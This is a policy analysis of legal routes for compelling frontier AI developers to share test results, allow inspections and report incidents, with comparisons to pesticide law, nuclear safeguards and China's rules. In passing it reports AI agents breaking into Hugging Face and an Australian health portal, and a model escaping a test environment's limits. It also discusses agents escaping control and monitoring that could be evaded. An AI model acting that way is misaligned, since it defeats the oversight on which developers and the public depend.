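Monsanto, a chemical company in Missouri, had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental studies it needed to register its pesticides. A 1978 law let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) use such studies when it considered a competitor's application, and release most of them to the public. The competitor had to offer payment for studies less than 15 years old, and an arbitrator set the price if the two companies couldn't agree. Monsanto sued, and the trial court blocked the law, partly because it let competitors benefit at Monsanto's expense.

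The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with Monsanto that a trade secret can be property. The owner's advantage comes from excluding others, so the owner loses that property once competitors can use the data, even if the data remain useful to it. But the EPA's use of a study could be a taking only if Monsanto reasonably expected secrecy when it submitted the study, so the outcome depended on the submission date.

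| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said at the time | Could later use or disclosure be a taking? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about keeping safety data secret | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA would not publish trade secrets, or use them for a competitor without consent | Yes |
| After 30 September 1978 | Ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients, then sharing, with payment until year 15; the EPA could publish most safety data at any time | No |

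Justice O’Connor (1984), in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Company*, disagreed about the first period and thought that Monsanto could have expected secrecy then too.

After 1978 Monsanto knew the terms and could either accept them in return for the right to sell a pesticide in the United States, or keep its data secret and sell only abroad. The terms still had to be rationally related to a legitimate public interest. Avoiding duplicate research and letting more companies into the market were good enough reasons, although competitors benefited most directly.

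Even for data from the middle period, Monsanto could not stop the EPA. It had to go to arbitration first and could then sue the federal government for any shortfall. If a secret lost $12 million in value and the arbitrator awarded $8 million, Monsanto could claim the other $4 million. Compensating a company for a secret's lost value could cost much more than the European chemicals rule, under which a newcomer pays a share of what a study cost to produce.

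### Test results, rivals and model weights

A duty to send evaluation results to an authority is the easiest to defend under *Monsanto*, because competitors still don't see the results. Federal officials who reveal trade secrets without legal permission commit a crime. The pesticide law extended a similar penalty to the EPA's contractors, and an AI law could extend one to independent evaluators.

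Passing the results to a rival is closer to what Monsanto fought. If Congress passed a law on 1 March 2027 requiring developers to share future results, a developer could hardly claim that it expected secrecy for a test it ran that summer. But any results it had given the government in 2026 under a legal guarantee of confidentiality would resemble Monsanto's data from the middle period, and the government might have to pay for sharing them. The safest law would apply only to new results and set a way to price them. Officials should also be careful about what they promise now, because a blanket guarantee of secrecy could be expensive to withdraw.

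Model weights and training methods are much harder to share lawfully. A rival with a developer's weights could run the same model without paying to train it, so the developer could lose billions of dollars. Even the 1978 pesticide law generally kept manufacturing processes from the public unless the EPA found disclosure necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk. A court might also doubt that a rival needs the weights for safety when an evaluator could examine the model on the developer's own computers. If an authority needs the weights, it should inspect them there too, so the developer would have little loss to claim.

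Lawyers could disagree about whether advance notice is enough. Monsanto got a registration in exchange for its data, but the United States has no equivalent licence to give a frontier developer. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies submit ingredient lists, which the state could publish. The companies knew about the law in advance but got little in return. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government could not demand part of a farmer's raisin crop in exchange for letting him sell the rest. The Court distinguished *Monsanto* partly on the ground that raisins, unlike pesticides, are not dangerous.

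A developer would argue that selling software is an ordinary business, like selling raisins, while the government would compare a frontier model to a pesticide. The government's comparison is fairly strong for a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, and weaker for information that has little to do with such dangers.

A recent ruling on medicines favours the government. Oregon makes drug companies explain large price increases, and the state can publish their trade secrets if the public interest requires it. By December 2023 companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets, and the state had published none of them. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected the industry's argument that every such publication would be a taking.

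PhRMA, the drug companies' trade association, has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. In its petition, PhRMA (2026) interprets the ruling as barring drug makers from ever bringing a takings claim over their secrets. One question in the case is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can have any reasonable expectation of secrecy (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O'Day*, 2026). In June the justices asked the federal government for its opinion (Scherer, *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*, 2026). Even a win for Oregon might not settle the matter for AI, because frontier developers were hardly regulated when they built many of their current methods.

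### xAI's lawsuit over training data

Since 1 January 2026, a California law called AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data that covers twelve topics, including where the data came from and whether they include personal information. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, challenged the law in court on 29 December 2025. AB 2013 isn't aimed at catastrophic risk, but other companies could use SpaceXAI's arguments against laws that are.

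xAI claimed that the law took its trade secrets. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts this because a developer can say that it filters its data without revealing how. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have published their summaries without apparent difficulty. Both also see points in xAI's favour. The law covers models released since 2022, before xAI could have known about it, and Hattingh thinks confidential reports to a regulator might have met some of the public's needs.

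In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that xAI was "not likely to succeed" on this claim as the company had presented it. xAI had not identified its secrets precisely enough. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports, for example, that the company had not said its methods of cleaning data were distinctive. The judge accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, so a company with a more specific complaint might do better.

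California's frontier safety law, SB 53, is less vulnerable because developers may remove trade secrets from what they publish. Sokhansanj calls this a safety valve. But a developer could also use redactions to hide an embarrassing weakness. The state could reduce that risk by requiring developers to give it an unredacted copy.

### Facts, opinions and compelled speech

The First Amendment protects a company's right not to speak, so xAI also objected to having to describe its data at all. Courts use three main tests for laws that require disclosure:

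- Under strict scrutiny, the law must be a narrow way to serve a compelling public interest. Most laws fail.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, it must directly advance a substantial interest without going much further than it needs to.
- Under the *Zauderer* test, a duty to state plain facts about a product or service needs only a reasonable connection to a legitimate purpose, and must not be unduly burdensome.

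The last test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose this because the information was factual and uncontroversial.

The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny to these requirements because they made companies state opinions on controversial subjects. It held that the requirements probably violated the First Amendment, and in 2025 California agreed not to enforce them.

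A court could treat an AI safety report as fact or as opinion. The number of times a model helped a tester past a step in making a weapon is a fact about a product. A developer's judgement that a risk is catastrophic, or small enough to accept, looks more like an opinion. The Ninth Circuit blocked a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger, and AI developers disagree about risk too. California could reply that a safety framework only describes what a developer plans to do about a danger in its own product, and that many companies already have to describe such plans.

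Requiring a company to report to an authority is usually legally safer than requiring it to make statements to the public. In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld Oregon's drug price reporting requirement, noting that courts have often treated publication by the state as the narrower option. The company can still publish its own view. But confidentiality alone does not protect a law from being struck down. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court applied strict scrutiny to confidential reports in which online companies had to judge whether their services might expose children to harmful material.

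A law would therefore be easiest to defend in court if it required developers to send test results and facts about incidents to the authority, and the authority published its own conclusions. A law that required developers to publish opinions about catastrophic risk would be the most vulnerable to legal challenge.

Judge Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny to AB 2013. According to the order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints in part, the summaries help customers choose between models, and nothing in the law's wording suggests that California wants to influence the models' output.

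xAI appealed. On 18 November the appeal judges seemed sceptical and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports transparency laws for AI, which is notable because the institute exists to defend free speech.

The court's reasoning in xAI's lawsuit matters as much as the result. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could undermine the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Even under intermediate scrutiny, companies would have better grounds to sue, and possibly to delay new rules, than under the *Zauderer* test.

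xAI has also challenged laws that affect what its models produce. In April 2026 it sued over a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. It argued that the law would force it to change the answers of its chatbot, Grok, to match the state's views, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). In July it challenged Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people. A judge refused to block the ban in September, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, as AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026) explains. xAI has appealed.

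A developer could make a similar argument against an order to suspend a model. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor wanted to post encryption software online despite export controls. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should also consider what the code can do. An order to stop a model from carrying out cyberattacks would therefore be easier to defend than one based on the opinions the model expresses.

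### Inspections without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment generally requires officials to get a warrant before searching a business. The main exception covers industries the government has long regulated closely. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police searched a junkyard for stolen car parts without a warrant. The Supreme Court allowed this because the state had a substantial interest in stopping car theft, needed surprise inspections to do it, and had a law that limited when officers could search and what they could look at.

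In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court kept the exception for closely regulated industries narrow. Los Angeles let police demand a hotel's guest register on the spot and made refusal a crime. The Court struck this down because the owner had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. It had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. It held that hotels, unlike those businesses, posed no clear and significant risk to the public.

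The government could use that last point to argue that frontier AI belongs on the list. A developer could answer that its industry has almost no history of close regulation, and that if a new law were enough to bring an industry under the exception, the exception would soon cover every business. The developer's argument is probably stronger for now.

Congress could get inspectors in without winning that argument. It could let an authority demand access but allow the developer, say, 48 hours to object to a judge. The developer would be forbidden to delete anything in the meantime. For surprise visits, officials could get an administrative warrant. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), they can get one without suspecting a violation if they choose companies by a neutral plan. In an emergency, they could act without a warrant.

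Using private evaluators may not avoid the Fourth Amendment issue. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules. Evaluators could also count as acting for the government if the law requires a developer to admit them. Access that a developer offers voluntarily, as Anthropic did in September, doesn't raise this problem.

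### Agencies without clear authority

An agency can act only within the powers Congress gave it. The EPA had used an obscure part of the Clean Air Act to push power companies from coal towards gas and renewable energy. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court said that an agency claiming a power of such economic and political importance must point to clear permission from Congress.

In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a law means, ending a 40-year practice of accepting an agency's reading of an unclear law if it was reasonable. The case began when a federal agency told herring fishermen to pay up to about $710 a day for the observers who monitored their catch. Lower courts had accepted the agency's reading as reasonable. An agency that used a general statute to make AI developers pay for evaluators would face a similar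 challenge.

These rulings strengthen the case against stretching old laws to cover AI, including the doubtful use of export controls against Anthropic in June. The government could reply that judges defer more to the president on national security, and that Congress wrote the export law broadly. But in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that an emergency powers law did not let the president impose tariffs, so invoking an emergency does not guarantee that courts will uphold the president's actions.

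New legislation could avoid most of this trouble. The FRONTIER Act would expressly give the Commerce Secretary the power to suspend a model and would define the danger that justifies a suspension. *Loper Bright* still allows Congress to leave choices to an agency, so a law could also tell officials to update technical tests as models change, provided it said so clearly and set limits.

Officials should also make the final decisions. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court let a federal agency rely on a private company's financial projections because the agency kept control. An evaluator could recommend that the government suspend a model, but a law that let the evaluator order the suspension would be easier to challenge in court.

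### Fines and juries

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, used to bring some fraud cases before its own judges. In one, it imposed a $300,000 penalty on George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, and his firm. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that he had a right to a jury because the claim resembled a common-law claim for fraud and the penalty was meant to punish.

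The Court did not overrule *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which let a workplace safety agency impose fines without a jury for violations of duties that Congress had newly created. An AI authority could argue that a 72-hour deadline for incident reports is such a duty, since nothing like it existed at common law. A developer could answer that the Court read the older case narrowly in *Jarkesy* and that any fine meant to punish belongs in court. The developer would have a stronger argument if the authority accused it of lying in a report, because lying in a report is close to fraud.

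Both arguments could apply to the same incident. If a developer reported a break-in two weeks late and falsely said that nobody had lost data, the authority might be able to fine it for the delay without a jury but need one to fine it for the lie.

The safer design is for the government to sue for fines in court. SB 53 already leaves such suits to California's attorney general. The Seventh Amendment, which guarantees juries in federal civil cases, doesn't apply to state courts anyway, though states have their own jury rules. Going to court takes longer, and jurors may struggle with technical evidence about a model. A fine for each day of delay would reduce a company's incentive to drag out the case.

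*Jarkesy* concerned fines, so the authority could still quickly suspend a dangerous model or withdraw an evaluator's licence without a jury, as long as it followed a fair procedure and a judge could review the decision. It could also settle, as the road safety regulator did with Takata, since a company can give up its right to a trial.

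## What an international body could compel

National laws mostly stop at the border, but AI agents can operate across it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australian officials can question OpenAI, but they can't inspect computers in the United States without permission from someone there.

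An international body usually could not compel developers directly, because treaties bind states. Each member state would have to pass a law requiring its companies to do what the treaty says. The EU is an exception, since its AI Act directly binds developers, including foreign ones that sell in Europe. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has inspected nuclear sites since the early 1960s, is a good test of how much the usual treaty-based arrangement can achieve.

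### How the IAEA checks nuclear material

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build any and must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The standard agreement works like this:

1. The country declares its nuclear material and where it keeps it.
2. A national authority makes each plant operator measure its material and keep records.
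3. IAEA inspectors compare the records with their own measurements. They put seals and cameras on stores so that they don't have to recount everything on each visit.
4. If the agency can't confirm that the country has diverted nothing, its board of 35 member states can report the country to the UN Security Council.

The basic check is a sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

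Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg. It should have 210 kg left. If inspectors find 201 kg, 9 kg is missing, and the agency treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. Accounting alone isn't enough for a large plant, because one that handles 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1 per cent could be wrong by 80 kg, or about ten bombs' worth. The agency therefore also needs its seals and cameras.

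### North Korea's refusal

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. The country then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from reactor fuel, all of it in 1990.

The inspectors' samples contradicted this. Freshly separated plutonium contains almost no americium, but about 5 per cent of one isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium within a year and about 14 per cent within three, so a laboratory can work out when somebody separated the plutonium. The samples pointed to at least three separations between 1989 and 1991. American satellite photographs also showed two sites that North Korea seemed to have disguised, and the agency suspected that they held waste from the undeclared work.

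On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's head, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection of the two sites. The standard agreement allows one if a country's information and the ordinary inspections aren't enough. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military. The board repeated the demand and set a one-month deadline. On 12 March, before the month was up, North Korea gave the three months' notice that the treaty requires before a country can leave.

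The board referred the case to the Security Council on 1 April. In May the Council merely called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal, and China abstained even on that. North Korea suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it was due to take effect, but still kept inspectors out of the two sites.

North Korea's October 1994 deal with the United States achieved more. The country froze its reactor and its plutonium plant in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors, and IAEA inspectors watched the freeze for eight years. The deal collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

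The IAEA could demand access, and it could detect and report a false declaration, but it could not force a country to let inspectors in. North Korea stopped for a while in return for fuel oil and reactors, which only other countries could offer. Those countries would have had much less reason to bargain in 1994 if the inspectors had not found the discrepancy two years earlier.

### Wider access from 1997

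After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. They had mostly checked the material that Iraq declared. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that lets inspectors look for what a country has not declared. The country has to report on its uranium mines, nuclear research and production of parts such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit places with no declared material at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, and can swab for tiny radioactive particles.

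A country has to agree to the protocol separately. More than 140 have done so, but North Korea never did, and Iran has twice begun to follow it and then stopped.

### Can inspectors count AI?

Nuclear inspectors have an easier job because bomb material is hard to make, its production needs specialised plants, and the work leaves traces that last for years. Large-scale AI training is also hard to hide. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in several American laws and bills, would then need about 29,000 chips for 100 days. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the data centre would need about 40 megawatts. Satellite images can reveal a site like that, power companies can notice it, and few factories can make the chips.

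*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates three tasks for inspectors: finding the chips, checking that known chips are not doing a large training run, and checking that a model's evaluation results are genuine. Finding chips is the most like counting plutonium. The second task is harder because a data centre can switch from answering customers' questions to training a new model without visible change to the building. For the third, inspectors have to know that the developer tested the same model it uses.

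Model weights are much harder to track than chips. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a drive the size of a phone. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector comparing opening and closing inventories would find nothing missing.

A country that left an AI treaty could also act very quickly. In the example above, a country with 290,000 chips instead of 29,000 could finish the same training run in about ten days, provided it could use them all together. By contrast, North Korea took almost four years to test a bomb after it left the nuclear treaty. An AI treaty that let countries keep large working data centres would therefore need inspectors who could raise the alarm within days and governments that had already agreed how to respond.

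### A draft treaty against superintelligence

One of the most detailed recent proposals comes from Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft would create a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until it was safe to do so. Its main provisions are these:

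- **Chips.** Countries would move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to declared sites where inspectors could monitor it.
- **Training.** Countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor smaller ones down to 10²².
- **Research.** Countries would prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating easier, such as ways to train a model across many scattered computers.
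- **Inspection.** A technical body with staff from member countries would check compliance and could demand access to suspicious sites.

The training limit of 10²⁴ operations is a hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold in American state laws, so the treaty would halt frontier training. Someone with 16 hidden chips would need about five years to reach the limit at the chip speed assumed above, which is why such a small cluster could stay undeclared. People could keep using existing models, and factories could keep making chips.

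Limits on research are probably the hardest rules to enforce. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that they may be necessary because AI can still improve through better data and algorithms if a treaty controls only computing power. Training runs below the limit would produce steadily stronger models. But a new algorithm may exist only in a few people's heads and on their laptops, so inspectors would have to question scientists and perhaps read their messages. A government could also use a vague ban to harass researchers whose work had nothing to do with superintelligence.

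Scher and colleagues concede that the technology for checking chips is immature. Until it improves, inspectors would probably have to stay at the data centres all the time, or countries would have to switch the chips off. Lighter checks on sensitive sites would make the treaty easier for governments to accept, but other members might then think it unfair.

Scher and colleagues also warned that monitoring would get harder as models improved. In August 2025 they could assume that a model already in use did little to help build superintelligence, so inspectors could focus on training. Now that AI helps to build its successors, inspectors would also need to know what running models were being used for, which could expose the private data of millions of customers.

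Even with perfect technology, the draft would need consent from the countries with the most to lose. The nuclear treaty requires inspections in countries that have promised not to build bombs, while the five nuclear powers it recognises choose which civilian sites to open. An AI treaty would have to put the United States and China under inspection first. Both governments would also have to believe that superintelligence was close and dangerous enough to justify giving up the medicines, profits and military advantages they expect from better models, and neither has said it believes this.

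### Models that anyone can download

A treaty could do very little about models whose weights are already public, because nobody can recall every copy, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can remove its safeguards.

Many of the best downloadable models are Chinese. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got round the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). But the same article reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, to investigate the July break-in because the more tightly restricted American models were less useful. A treaty that banned all open models would take tools like that away from defenders.

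An authority therefore has to check a model before its weights become public. It could require tests of the model after someone has tried to remove its safeguards, since others will do this once they have a copy. If a dangerous model got out anyway, governments would have to protect the systems it could attack, much as they do after criminals learn of a new software flaw.

### What China requires of its developers

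China already compels its developers to cooperate with the authorities under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. A company offering the public a service that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. If officials inspect a company, it must explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works, and give them technical help. When a company finds that its model has produced illegal content, it must stop the output, correct the model and report the matter. Officials can suspend a service if the company refuses to fix a violation.

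Much of this is censorship. The supporting national standard lists 31 risks, and the first group covers content that violates "core socialist values". A model should give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of 1,000 or more test questions. The measures also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, which leaves a gap for internal models that EU law may share.

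China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents require much faster reporting than the American AI laws do. Since November 2025 most network operators have had four hours to report a serious incident, such as a leak of a million people's personal data, and operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour. But an AI agent that escaped its developer's control without damaging a network or exposing data might not count as a reportable incident.

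Chinese officials have started to address that danger. In May 2026 three government bodies issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and directs developers to improve at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The Standard reports that China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents but, unlike Anthropic, has not proposed putting independent monitors inside companies.

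On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on advanced AI. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a developer would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of any model that used at least 10²⁶ training operations, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. The licensing rules were only a draft, but exporters had to begin registering such exports immediately.

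The ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). It probably also wanted to protect valuable technology, since the same proposal covered solar panels. The controls would not apply to models already public, and open-source exports could get automatic licences. The controls would therefore do little to stop developers from releasing weights unless officials began to refuse those licences.

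### If only one country slows down

The most common objection to compulsion is that a country that restrains its own developers lets another take the lead. After meeting President Xi in September, President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that it led China by at least a year (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). People who make this objection worry that a less careful government would build the most powerful systems first, and that the United States would then face the same danger with less influence over how anyone used the technology.

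The objection is stronger for some measures than for others. Incident reports take a developer almost no time. A 90-day review before release would use up about a quarter of a one-year lead, but if the developer could train its next model during the review, the delays from successive reviews would not accumulate. Delays from 90-day halts to all training would accumulate, and four halts would use up the whole year. The leading country can also choose to use part of its lead for safety, which is easier than slowing down when a rival is a week behind.

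There are three main replies to the objection, and each of them works in some circumstances.

A country can apply the same rules to every developer that sells there, so a foreign company gains no advantage with local customers by being less careful. This gives countries with large markets a lot of influence over companies that want to sell there. These rules don't reach a foreign army's models or a company that can do without those customers.

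Export limits that keep a country's rivals short of chips let it accept more delay at home. ChinaTalk reports that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by October, a fifth of the American threshold. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits again, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the United States might not need international cooperation if strong chip controls and very strong protection of weights preserved its lead. But China is developing its own chips, and one theft of weights could erase much of that lead. A government trying to catch up will also be reluctant to let inspectors count its chips while a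 rival is restricting its supply.

Countries can make reciprocal commitments, in which each restrains itself only if the other does. Congress could pass a law that required a delay only once China had an equivalent rule and both sides could check compliance, so that neither country had to slow down alone. But each government could wait indefinitely for the other, so they would probably do better to begin with something easy, such as reporting incidents.

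China's rules weaken the claim that only American companies would face restrictions. But those rules control what developers release and how agents behave, not how fast models improve, so they don't prove that China would accept a slowdown.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No current international initiative compels developers to do anything. On 9 November the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies joined them, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI (Haber, *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi*, 2026). The signatories promised a common framework for managing risk, clearer responsibility and an early warning system for serious incidents. According to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can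 it do?*, they also plan a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format so that outsiders can compare models.

BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Call. The Call does not bind its signatories. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with its contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow up.

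On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he hopes the G20 countries will sign it at a summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives the compact's aims as human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI does good. Burnham also offered other countries the help of the AI Security Institute, whose budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart. A country that passed an AI law but had no testers of its own could use that help before anyone signs the compact.

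On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He suggested starting with common safety standards, a system for assessing risks and minimum rules for oversight (Digi24, *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*). His term ends this month, so his successor will have to pursue the idea. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments (dpa-AFX, *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI*, 2026), but neither can inspect a company.

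In September, twenty countries proposed exploring an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and call states together when AI reached certain levels of ability. On the same day, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026).

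One UN body, the Security Council, can impose duties on countries without their consent. In 2004 it ordered every country to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. It could in principle order every country to regulate frontier AI developers too, but the United States and China can each veto such an order.

The United States and China have made some modest agreements. In September they decided to set up a channel for AI incidents. In November, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human decision. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how anyone would check this.

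The incident channel may be the more useful of the two, but it depends on domestic law. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their big AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. The United States has no federal law requiring such reports. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting duty, American officials would at least have incident reports to share.
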